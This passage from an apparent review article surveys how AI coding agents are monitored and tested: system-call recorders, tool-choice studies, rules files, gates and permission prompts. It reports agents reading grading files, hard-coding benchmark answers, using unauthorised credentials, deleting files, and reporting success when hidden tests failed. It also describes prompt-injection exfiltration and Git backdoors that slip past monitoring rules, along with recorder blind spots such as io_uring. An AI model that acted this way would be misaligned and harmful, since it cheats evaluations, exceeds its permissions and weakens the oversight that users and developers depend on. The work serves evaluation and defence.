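| Combinations with three passing runs | 40 | 27 | 21 | 88 |
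| Activity unrelated to the task | 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 (18%) |
| Grading files read (included in the row above) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 (7%) |
| Developers' guidance unused | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 (17%) |

The overall percentages combine models that behaved very differently. The agent read the grading files in six combinations, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is 22% of that model's combinations. In two combinations, also with DeepSeek, the agent ran the benchmark's reference solution instead of working out an answer.

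These two findings are the firmest because the name of a file or script is almost enough to establish them. The other labels depend more on judgement. The two researchers agreed on nearly every case, but they may have shared a debatable standard. They counted the DuckDuckGo search in the citation task as unrelated activity, although searching the web for a suspicious title seems a sensible way to check whether a publication exists. "Guidance unused" is also a broad label. GPT-5.6 Terra received it on the citation task because it never opened the validation scripts, even though it had read the skill's main instructions and queried Crossref. Someone who applied the labels more strictly could arrive at lower figures for both categories.

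Unrequested network access matters more when an agent sends data out. Bühler and colleagues cite a case, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The agent already had the correct data on its machine and uploaded it only so that its browser tool would have a web address to cite. A test that checks only the answer would not detect the upload.

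### The backdoor that matched no rule

AgentSpy has four general groups of prohibitions, which cover reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts not on the task's list.

Bühler and colleagues tested these rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. Codex, running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, performed each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks and raised no alert in the 32 runs where no attack took place.

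The rules caught every completed case of data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware. All four misses were backdoors, in which a script added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings as a place to send code. The settings file is inside the workspace and the agent never sent anything to the address, so no rule matched. A rule against new Git addresses would catch this attack but also raise alerts on tasks that legitimately add one. The experiment included only one attack from each category, so other kinds of data theft or malware might get past the rules.

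Recording could also slow the agent down and so change its behaviour. Bühler and colleagues timed twelve combinations of model and task, running each ten times with the recorders and ten times without, and found no significant difference. The median run was faster with recording in eight of the twelve, almost certainly by chance. Run times varied so much that the test could detect only large effects. Any slowdown is therefore probably small compared with the ordinary variation between runs, but the experiment doesn't rule one out.

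### Linking actions to messages

AgentSpy's graph shows that the agent opened a file, but not which of the model's messages led to it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool that records both the agent's actions and the messages. It uses eBPF to copy the messages when the program encrypts or decrypts them, so it doesn't need a proxy.

AgentSight links messages to system events by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call. It then uses a second language model to check the linked record for problems. A match on all three checks doesn't prove that the reply caused the event, since a background process could open the same file at the same moment. Zheng and colleagues therefore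 overstate the method when they say it establishes causes definitively.

In AgentSight's main security example, an agent had to build a program whose README file led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. This was a single staged case, so it gives no error rate. AgentSpy's rules always give the same result for the same record and name the system call responsible, but someone has to think of each rule in advance. AgentSight's second model might recognise an attack that nobody anticipated, but it could miss one or be misled by text in the record.

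AgentSight's independence also depends on the setup. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the project's own description of a recent version, full recording requires Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, and for Cursor, the tool reads the session files that the agents save, so it can't independently check the agent's log.

An agent's log can also lose track of its effects when the agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks each file the agent's processes write, and then each process that reads a marked file. In a staged test, a script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program then read it. Agent-Warden traced this sequence in all 120 runs, while Langfuse, a tool that logs events from inside the agent's software, lost track at the file. However, when a program started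 by the agent ends, Agent-Warden marks its parent process even if no data passed between them. The slowdown was 0.2% to 3.5% on a repeated, scripted workload, which allows more precise measurement than live agents do.

### Purpose and remote processing

Even a good record of system calls can leave the purpose of an action unclear. grith's *Wait - is this even Codex, or is it malware?* describes a session in which Codex, with its own safeguards switched off, was working on a network bug. Over four and a half minutes, one thread in Codex's processes tried 2,090 times to read files and directories far outside the project. The paths covered 707 directories, and every one contained a word such as "secret", "token" or "credential".

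Grith logged only operations that triggered its filters, which look for words related to passwords. An indiscriminate search of the whole disk could therefore have left the same record as a targeted search for passwords, as the company acknowledges. It established that the requests came from Codex's processes, but not whether the model had decided on the search, a hidden instruction had prompted it, or a compromised component was responsible. The company does not report the model's messages from those minutes, which might have helped identify the cause.

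System calls also don't show what a remote server does with the data the agent sends it. They show that the agent connected to the server, and sometimes which file it had just opened. This limit also applies to the model provider's server, which receives the text of every file the model reads.

A recorder can also miss activity on the user's own machine. Cui and colleagues report that theirs misses files that a program reads by mapping them into memory, and operations submitted through io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program request many operations without a separate system call for each. In grith's test with the one-word reply, Codex tried to set up io_uring nine times per session. grith blocked every attempt and suspects that a default in some software library caused them. Where nothing blocks io_uring, a recorder that doesn't cover it could miss files that the agent opened.

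## What does the agent choose when the instructions leave it a choice?

System calls show what an agent did in one run, but not whether it would do the same in another run or project. A request to add a login page leaves an agent many decisions, such as which library to install and how to store the passwords. To find out how a product usually makes such decisions, testers give several products the same repository and the same request, which leaves one decision open. They then repeat the request and count each product's choices.

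### Fixing everything except the choice

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) applied this method to 20 kinds of tool, such as databases and payment services. Ong and Vikati gave Claude Code 2.1.39 four small projects, including a website in the JavaScript framework Next.js and a data service in the Python framework FastAPI. A typical prompt was "i need a database, what should i use", and they worded each question five ways. They restored the project's files after every prompt so one choice could not affect the next. Three models answered each prompt three times, which produced 2,430 replies.

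None of the prompts named a tool. A prompt that offers two databases shows which of the two the agent prefers, but the agent might have chosen neither on its own. Claude Code mentioned Redux, a popular library for managing a web app's data, in 23 replies but never made it the main recommendation. The count could have been very different if the prompts had asked whether to use Redux.

The wording of a question can affect which tool the agent chooses, even when the question doesn't name a tool. In a study by the company Amplifying, rephrasing a question changed the top tool in about 24% of cases. Part of that could be chance, since three identical runs all agreed only 73% of the time. Amplifying also reports that the agent made different choices when asked the same questions in English and Chinese.

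The repository often mattered more. For logins, 91% of Claude Code's picks for the Next.js site were the library NextAuth.js, but it wrote its own code every time for the Python service. The pooled figure of 48% for custom code describes neither project. The model mattered too. To connect the Next.js site to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the library Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 picked its rival Drizzle every time. A report that Claude Code prefers Drizzle is therefore incomplete unless it names the model.

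### Tools and libraries

Claude Code made a clear main pick in 2,073 of the replies. In 252 of those (12%), it wrote the feature itself, more often than it picked any single tool. In some categories, it nearly always picked the same tool. It chose GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests automatically, in 152 of 162 picks in that category, and Stripe in 64 of 70 picks for payments.

Ong and Vikati produced these counts by having Claude Code itself read each reply and extract the main pick. When they checked 50 of the "custom code" labels by hand, about 80% were right. The labels come from the text of the replies, some of which only made a recommendation, although Ong and Vikati describe the study as a record of what Claude Code installed. Another 357 replies contained no clear pick, over half of them because Claude Code asked a question or requested permission first.

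Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave 60 prompts in 12 categories to Claude Code 2.1.78 with Opus 4.6 and to Codex 0.114.0 with GPT-5.3. Each agent produced 735 replies across five projects. A simple pattern-matching program labelled the replies, and a spot check suggested that it was about 90% accurate. A manual review of all 1,470 replies then corrected 224 labels (15%). The February labels warrant more caution because far fewer of them were checked by hand.

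The two agents had the same most common pick in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. The choice could again depend more on the repository than on the agent. According to Amplifying's slides for the study, both agents mostly chose the Rack::Attack library for rate limiting in a Ruby on Rails project.

The differences that attracted the most attention involve products owned by the agents' makers. OpenAI, which makes Codex, bought Statsig, a service for testing new features on some of an app's users. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. Codex recommended Statsig first in 20 of 75 replies. Claude Code never recommended it first, though it mentioned Statsig in 21 replies. Claude Code recommended Bun in 19 of 30 replies about running JavaScript, compared with 4 of 30 for Codex.

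Ong rightly leaves the cause open, although this looks like favouritism. One of the JavaScript prompts asked if there was "something faster than what we have", and speed is Bun's main selling point. The 30 replies come from ten combinations of wording and project, each run three times, so they are weaker evidence than replies to 30 separate questions. In one reply that counted as a pick for Bun, Claude Code added that the Next.js server would still run on Node.

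The methods sections of Amplifying's studies name no outside funder. Amplifying sells benchmarking to companies that want coding agents to use their products, so it benefits if those companies believe that agents' picks shape the market. The studies assume this without testing it, and it might not hold, because developers can reject an agent's recommendation.

### Model, harness or training data

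A difference between Claude Code and Codex could come from the model, the system prompt or another part of the harness, because the comparison changes all of them at once.

Ong and Vikati's February study is more informative because they kept Claude Code's version fixed and changed only the model, so the shift from Prisma to Drizzle must come from the model unless the harness gives each model different instructions. Ong and Vikati suggest that the newer models learned from more recent data, but Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models. A different mix of data or a later stage of training could still explain the shift, but outsiders can't inspect either.

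The Fable report repeated the February prompts with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 11% to 14% of picks for the three older models, 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. Amplifying attributes the rise to the new generation of models. But it ran the older models in February and the newer ones in June, and the report's methods section doesn't give the version of Claude Code used in June. A change in Claude Code could account for part of the rise. Running Opus 4.6 again in June would have helped separate the two causes.

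The test projects also influenced the choices. Of Fable 5's 163 custom solutions, 53 came with the name of a commercial product that could replace them later. In one case, Claude Code explained that it wrote its own login system because the Supabase service requires an account that only the user can create. A developer who already had an account might have got a different answer.

Web searches are another possible cause. The software company Pinggy summarises a larger study by the firm Armature, in which Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%. If those figures are right, Codex's recommendations could change with the search results even when the product stays the same.

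To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester has to run the same model in two harnesses. Symbiotic Security's *Secure Coding* did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and in the company's own agent. Symbiotic reports that its own agent won on every measure, which needs independent checking, but the design is sound. The same design could help explain why Opus 4.6 recommends Bun. If the model still did so about 63% of the time in an open-source harness that never mentions Bun, the preference would almost certainly come from the model.

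### Security that nobody asked for

Testers can use the same approach to see whether an agent adds protections that the user didn't request. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2.1.88 with Opus 4.6 and Codex 0.116.0 with GPT-5.4 six tasks in sequence. Together the tasks produced a web app with logins, file uploads, search, admin pages, signed messages from another service, and settings for a public launch. The prompts described the features in detail but let the agent make choices such as how to store passwords. Each agent built the app three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js, for 12 sessions.

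Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests on each app. Twenty-five checked requirements stated in the prompts, such as rejecting an upload called `test.exe`, and eight checked for protections that were not in the prompts.

Results on the stated requirements depended more on the framework than on the agent. In FastAPI, Claude Code passed 24 of 25 tests in every session and Codex passed 23. In Next.js, Claude Code's results ranged from 60% to 92% and Codex's from 56% to 88%. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the frameworks to checks that FastAPI provides automatically. The one-test difference between the agents in FastAPI is doubtful, because they attribute it to Codex's method of storing passwords but say elsewhere that this method passes the test.

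Neither agent added much protection on its own. None of the 12 apps limited repeated login attempts or sent any of three common security headers, which make browsers block certain risky behaviour. Only three rejected weak passwords. But all 12 avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts and blocked attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder. The agents did about equally well in this group of checks, with Claude Code passing 20 of its 48 and Codex 19.

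The clearest difference was in how they stored passwords. Claude Code installed the library bcrypt every time, while Codex used functions built into the programming language. Both approaches are acceptable. Codex also wrote its own code for login tokens in two sessions, and the Python version had two weaknesses, including that it never checked the signing algorithm specified in a token. Claude Code used a library for this in all six of its sessions. The report's text lists two Codex sessions that used a library, while its table lists three. Both list two sessions with handwritten code.

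Automated scanners found no problems in the source code of any session. Manual checks of the running FastAPI apps found that both agents had left a full description of the app's interface open to the public. Other scanners might have flagged more. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by the security company DryRun, in which three agents built two apps without security guidance. One app was a racing game with no known issues at the start. DryRun's own scanner found eight issues in Claude's finished version, seven in Gemini's and six in Codex's.

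### A better score on Quran recitations

Some instructions set a goal and leave the agent to decide how to reach it. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, using a task from their own app, which checks whether people can recite the Quran from memory. The agent had to write a program that reads an error-prone speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses and splits the text by verse. The program also had to reject recordings that were not recitation. The dataset contained 258 recordings with correct answers.

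Each agent started from a file that rejected every recording. The agent could edit the file, run a scoring script and keep any change that improved the score, for up to 30 experiments or one hour. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and the starting file scored 2.0. Claude Code 2.1.198 ran Opus 4.8 and Codex 0.139.0 ran GPT-5.5.

| Run | Best score | Experiments | Verse numbers in the final code |
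|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

The mean was 0.0783 for Claude Code and 0.0071 for Codex, about eleven times lower (lower is better). Two Codex runs beat the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because two of its labels were inconsistent.

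Codex achieved part of this by writing answers into its code. The scoring script printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program got a recording wrong. One Codex solution contains a table that matches a single garbled transcript to its verse and is useless for any other recording. The counts above include every verse number in the final file, so a few may have a legitimate purpose.

It is harder to say how much of Codex's lead came from these answers. All six runs arrived at the same general method. After 13 experiments, about where Claude Code stopped, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, compared with 0.062 to 0.088 for Claude Code. So roughly half of the final gap existed by then. The rest came in later experiments, when Codex wrote special cases for its remaining errors. Scoring Codex's programs with the verse numbers removed would measure the effect directly, but the paper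 reports no such test.

The instructions did not prohibit Codex's special cases, which relied on memorised answers. They told the agent to improve the score, made the scoring script read-only and asked for the simpler of two equally good solutions. The developers wanted a program that would work on new recordings, and Claude Code wrote one without special cases although nobody had told it to avoid them. Both agents may, however, have broken the rule to continue until the budget ran out or about 15 experiments had brought no improvement. Judging by the paper's figures, all three Claude Code runs and two of the Codex runs stopped before either point.

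Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 107 of the recordings hidden from the agents, and Codex wrote no verse numbers into its code. On the hidden recordings, its mean error for identifying and dividing verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Its full score was worse (0.251 compared with 0.121) because one run accepted one of the only two recordings that were not recitation, which carried a 0.5-point penalty. Codex could therefore write a good general program. The best of the solutions now runs in the app.

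Memorisation disappeared after the researchers added a notice that hidden recordings existed, removed the correct answers from the error messages, and isolated the runs from each other. The paper's conclusion gives the notice too much credit by saying that memorisation disappeared "with one paragraph of disclosure". Removing the answers left Codex with far less to copy. Isolation was necessary because, in a discarded attempt, a Codex run had read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through the project's shared history. Each agent had three runs on one task, so the results describe these versions on this task and may not hold for later versions.

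### Mocks in real projects

Public repositories show what agents produce for real users, but usually not the users' instructions. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) used such repositories to study mocks, which stand in for real components such as a database. A mock makes a test faster and more predictable, but the test can pass even when the real component would fail.

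Hora and Robbes collected 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that each contained a configuration file for Claude, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. They classed 48,563 commits as agent work because an agent's name appeared as author or co-author. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for all other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the mock figures as shares of all commits.

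The gap is smaller when agent commits are compared with other commits in the same repository. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agent commits and 28% for other commits, which the paper classes as a small effect. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the figures were 27% and 24%, which it classes as negligible. Some of the overall gap may therefore come from the kinds of projects where people use agents heavily.

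The human comparison group may also include agents' work, because a developer can commit an agent's work without naming the agent, and the study then counts it as human. Hora and Robbes checked 500 commits labelled as agent work and found every label correct, but this check could not reveal agent commits that had been counted as human. If agents wrote many of the supposedly human tests, the true difference could be larger. The study also counts whole commits, so a commit with many new tests has more chances to include a mock.

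Even perfect labels would not show why agents use mocks. Developers may give agents the jobs that call for mocks, such as testing code that contacts a web service. They may also ask for mocks in a rules file, or edit the agent's tests before committing them. Hora and Robbes also did not measure whether any particular mock was unnecessary, although the term "over-mocked" implies that some were. An open-choice test could address both problems by giving agents and programmers the same untested code, asking for tests without mentioning mocks, and then breaking the real components to see whose tests fail.

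## Does the agent keep to the limits it is given?

A user may forbid an agent to publish a package, confine it to one folder, or require it to ask before deleting data. Whether the agent keeps to these limits depends partly on how the user sets them, because harnesses offer several ways to forbid an action and they work very differently.

### Instructions, prompts and gates

The simplest way to limit an agent is a written instruction, either in the user's request or in a rules file such as CLAUDE.md. The harness only passes this text to the model, so it will still run a forbidden command if the model's next reply contains one. A permission prompt holds the action until a person approves it, so it protects the user only if that person is paying attention. A gate is a filter outside the model that compares each of the model's requests with a fixed list, blocks any that match and logs the attempt.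 Claude Code's built-in "deny" rules work much like a gate, while its "ask" rules produce permission prompts.

Instructions, approval prompts and gates need different kinds of evidence. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so testing an instruction means running the agent many times with it and many times without it, in an environment where the agent could break the rule. Testing an approval prompt takes human participants, because the tester needs to know whether people notice a dangerous request among harmless ones. A gate gives the same answer to the same request every time, so the tester can send it every request it should block and some it should allow, then check the records of the service behind it to see what got through.

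Many users probably don't know which kind of limit they have set. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls can't read the contents of a commit. A language model sorted 4,661 candidate sentences and marked 870 as security rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample of 180. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule.

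Yan's method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and the sample came from a GitHub search that returns at most 1,000 results, so the true share could be somewhat different. The study also didn't check whether developers had turned on the available controls. But a developer who writes either of those two rules gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

### A rules file with and without a gate

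In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri set out to compare a rules file with a gate. The 278-word rules file covers common mistakes in payment and health-care software, such as storing passwords unprotected or using imprecise arithmetic for money. He compared runs with this file to runs with no file and to runs with a neutral 280-word file that contained no checkable rule. The neutral file is a good precaution because any extra text might change an agent's behavior. If an agent does worse with the rules file than with the neutral one, the rules are the likely cause.

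Dhuri wrote 20 small web services for the main tasks, each with three steps of work. Claude Code did all 20, while Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) did 12 each, as planned. Gemini CLI was meant to do all 20 too, but Dhuri's prepaid credit for it ran out, and it completed between 11 and 13, depending on the condition. He scored the work with hidden tests that he had written from the task descriptions before any agent ran.

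He also published nine predictions and the code for checking them the day before the runs began, so he could not choose a flattering measure afterwards. All four agents ran with their permission prompts off because he wanted to measure the file's effect on its own.

Most of the predictions were not confirmed. Dhuri expected fewer bugs with the rules file, and the first results seemed to support this. His automated checkers flagged 11 places in the code written without a file, 6 with the rules file and 14 with the neutral file. He then read all 31 without knowing which condition each came from, and every one was a false alarm. None of the agents had written a bug of the kinds he was looking for, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rules file prevents them.

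### Two rules that clash

The rules file did have one large effect, on a single agent. These are the average shares of hidden tests that passed at the final step:

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score because two of the rules conflict. One was to implement exactly what each task asked. The other required any function that might receive the same request twice, such as a payment, to be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. The function must therefore require a unique identifier with each request and ignore any request whose identifier it has already received. Codex CLI applied this rule to functions where the tasks hadn't mentioned it, including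 one that issues access keys. Dhuri's hidden tests failed because they never sent an identifier.

Dhuri had not planned the clash, and he accepts that Codex CLI's reading is defensible. The file also included instructions to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, which supports Codex CLI, and not to invent extra work, which supports the other three. The hidden tests follow Dhuri's interpretation, and a different author could have written tests that favoured Codex CLI.

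The size of the drop also depends on how Dhuri built the tasks. Codex CLI lost marks on six of its 12 services and scored below half on four. Each service is tiny, so one unexpected requirement can fail most of its tests, and a mistake in the first step carries over into the second and third. The perfect score with the neutral file makes it fairly clear that the rules caused the drop, but Dhuri ran each combination only once, so it is unclear how often Codex CLI would read the rules this way again.

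In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The reports were accurate about the tests it had written and run itself. All 11 steps come from the four services where it fell below half.

In this case the rules file failed because Codex CLI followed a rule further than its author intended. A tester who counted only broken rules would have missed the failure.

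### Five attempts in 90 runs

Dhuri tested four boundaries on the agents' actions in a separate set of tasks. For these tasks, Dhuri added one rule about the relevant boundary to the rules file. In the first situation, a service refused the agent's request, and the documentation described an older address marked "do not use". In the second, the agent's access token didn't work, but the agent could reach a more powerful token and a destructive admin function. In the third, material the agent would read contained a planted instruction to send its token to another address. In the fourth, the agent encountered a recommendation to install an invented software package.

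Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode each did five tasks per boundary in each of the three conditions, for a total of 15 runs per boundary in each condition. At the first three boundaries, the agents interacted with a mock service on the same machine. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent sent at least one forbidden request.

| Boundary | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, gate off |
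|---|---|---|---|
| Refused address | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive function | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 gated runs. They sent 11 forbidden requests, seven of them in a single run, and the gate blocked them all. All five runs were among OpenCode's 30, while Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in their combined 60, so the pooled rate of about 6% doesn't describe any of the agents well. Dhuri can't tell whether OpenCode or the DeepSeek model was responsible. The fourth boundary had no gate, and only one agent added the invented package, in a run with the neutral file.

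The table's columns differ in both the file and the gate, which was a mistake. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. The runs without the gate would have shown how often agents cross a boundary when nothing stops them, and whether the rules file makes that rarer. But his script ran those two conditions only with the gate on, which he discovered on 12 November, 18 days after the runs, while reading the gate's logs. Both conditions have zero successful crossings at these three boundaries because the gate made them impossible.

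The attempts are still informative because an agent normally makes its first forbidden request before it has encountered the gate, so the gate should have little influence on whether it tries. Before one of the five attempts, though, the agent had listed the running programs and could have seen that a gate was on. In six runs the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it, so only 84 of the 90 runs contained a real temptation. There were three attempts in one condition and two in the other, which is too few to tell whether the rules file made a difference.

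Even with the script fixed, Dhuri might have had too few runs to reach a verdict. His plan required at least 20 per condition at each boundary, and he had 15 because Gemini CLI did none of these tasks. If agents without a rules file crossed a boundary in 7 of 45 runs, as they did with the neutral file, two groups of 45 runs would probably be enough to detect a file that stopped every crossing. A tester would need roughly 260 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a file that halved the crossings.

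One result does suggest that a written rule can work. At the destructive boundary, the added rule told agents never to use a credential they hadn't received for the task. OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, the token never reached the service, although OpenCode tried to use it in one run and the gate blocked the request. Counting that attempt, OpenCode tried to use the token in one run with the rules file, compared with five without a file. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20, and Dhuri looked at many secondary measures, so he rightly says the result needs to be tested again.

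### What zero crossings mean

Several cells in these results are zeros, and it is easy to read too much into a zero. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of trying to cross a boundary in every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of 15 runs in a row without an attempt is then (1 − p)¹⁵. If p were 18%, this would still happen about 5% of the time. More exactly, the highest rate that 15 clean runs fail to exclude, at the usual 95% confidence, is

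p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

This is a one-sided bound, which limits only how high the rate could be. Dhuri uses two-sided intervals, whose upper ends for the same result are 20% or 22%, depending on the method. An agent that tries to cross a boundary in one run out of ten would still pass a 15-run test about a fifth of the time.

The evidence for any single agent is even weaker, because each group of 15 runs covers three agents with five runs each. Zero attempts in five runs is compatible with an attempt rate of up to 45%.

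Showing that a rate is below 1% takes far more work. The tester needs enough clean runs that 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 runs without a single attempt. If one attempt turns up, the requirement rises to 473 runs. Such low rates matter because people use agents so often. An agent that crosses a line in 1% of tasks has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks.

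This arithmetic suits a model's behaviour but not a gate's. For Dhuri's gate, 11 blocked requests out of 11 would show only that it fails less than 24% of the time. Because the gate follows a fixed list, a tester learns more by reading the list and trying each entry once. A gate's main weakness is that whoever wrote the list may have overlooked a forbidden action.

A measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hard cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to avoid such actions.

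### Do written rules change anything?

Earlier studies summarized by Dhuri had mixed results on whether rules files improve agents' work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with these files explored more and cost more to run, but did not clearly complete more tasks. Of three other evaluations, one found more success, one found shorter runs and fewer output tokens, and one found no measurable difference in correctness.

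The evidence that rules can steer an agent is stronger. According to the same summary, Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex CLI instruction files that no longer matched the project's code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. When the researchers added one sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Yan cites a finding that deleting one sentence about a task's scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

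Written rules often work, but they don't guarantee compliance. Dhuri describes ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. An instruction also has to reach the model. In another study that Dhuri summarises, agents opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them. A tester who sees an agent break a rule should therefore first check that the model received it, for example by reading a proxy transcript.

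*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a looser limit, the unstated expectation that an agent will do what the user asked and nothing more. Its roughly 7,400 tasks are based on 115 real repositories. The agent might have to complete a function, delete a file, move a function to another file and repair the references to it, or run a function and report the result. Afterwards the researchers compare the repository with the original, and a language model reads the run log to judge, for example, whether the agent changed the computer's set-up unnecessarily. The 11 measures include deleted files, altered code, excessive use of resources and failure to do the task.

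Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted a file that it shouldn't have in 12% of the paper's file-management tasks. In the tasks that only involved running or testing a function, it changed the computer's set-up unnecessarily in 28% and left behind files that nobody had requested in 79%. Many of those files were probably test scripts, which are untidy but harmless. The 98.5% figure in the paper's abstract is less relevant to limits. It is the highest rate at which any agent misread the project's dependencies, either by failing to read the right files or by reading too many, and it doesn't mean that the agent damaged anything. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

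Do and colleagues also tried to reduce these problems, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in two open-source harnesses. The table gives the average rate of these problems across the 11 measures, so lower is better.

| Change | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written permission rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Five specialised tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Rules and tools selected for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

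The written rules had mixed effects. Unrequested deletions rose from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents and fell from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands. The task failure rate rose in both, by 12 percentage points in smolagents, which the paper describes as slightly worse performance. The failure rates are uncertain because the model that judged failures agreed with human raters only 72% of the time.

Do and colleagues conclude that instructing an agent to behave well doesn't help much unless its tools change too. Their results support this for the rules they tested, but those were mostly general advice, such as inspecting the relevant files before acting. A short, specific prohibition might have worked better. The most successful version also combined written rules with new tools, so its success can't be credited to the tools alone.

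### Do people read the prompts?

Dhuri switched off the permission prompts. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, an agent could do much of its damage without breaking any permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission prompts, explains that an agent can go beyond its task while respecting every permission it has. For example, permission to edit files in a folder also covers unnecessary edits there.

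Users could catch some of this at an approval prompt if they read and understood it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the command starts a script, the user has to open the script to learn what it does.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. That is plausible, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, because attentive users would also approve 97% of the commands if that many were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so a tool that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

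A better test mixes in commands that the experimenter knows to be dangerous. Anthropic ran one, according to a second-hand account on the Hyrax blog. Human testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier behind Auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Human review did poorly, but Anthropic used these results to justify a new default in its own product, and testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

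*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing whether an agent keeps to its limits. A simulated agent goes beyond the user's request, and the study compares approval of each action, automatic review, and rules the user wrote in advance. It records how much of the overreach each method blocks, how many of the necessary actions still go through, and how much time people spend. The last two measures are needed because a system that blocked every action would get a perfect score on the first.

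### Damage that users reported

Controlled tests use small projects and fake secrets. The largest collection of reports on harm to real files is *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 290 public reports about 13 harnesses, mostly from GitHub and dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

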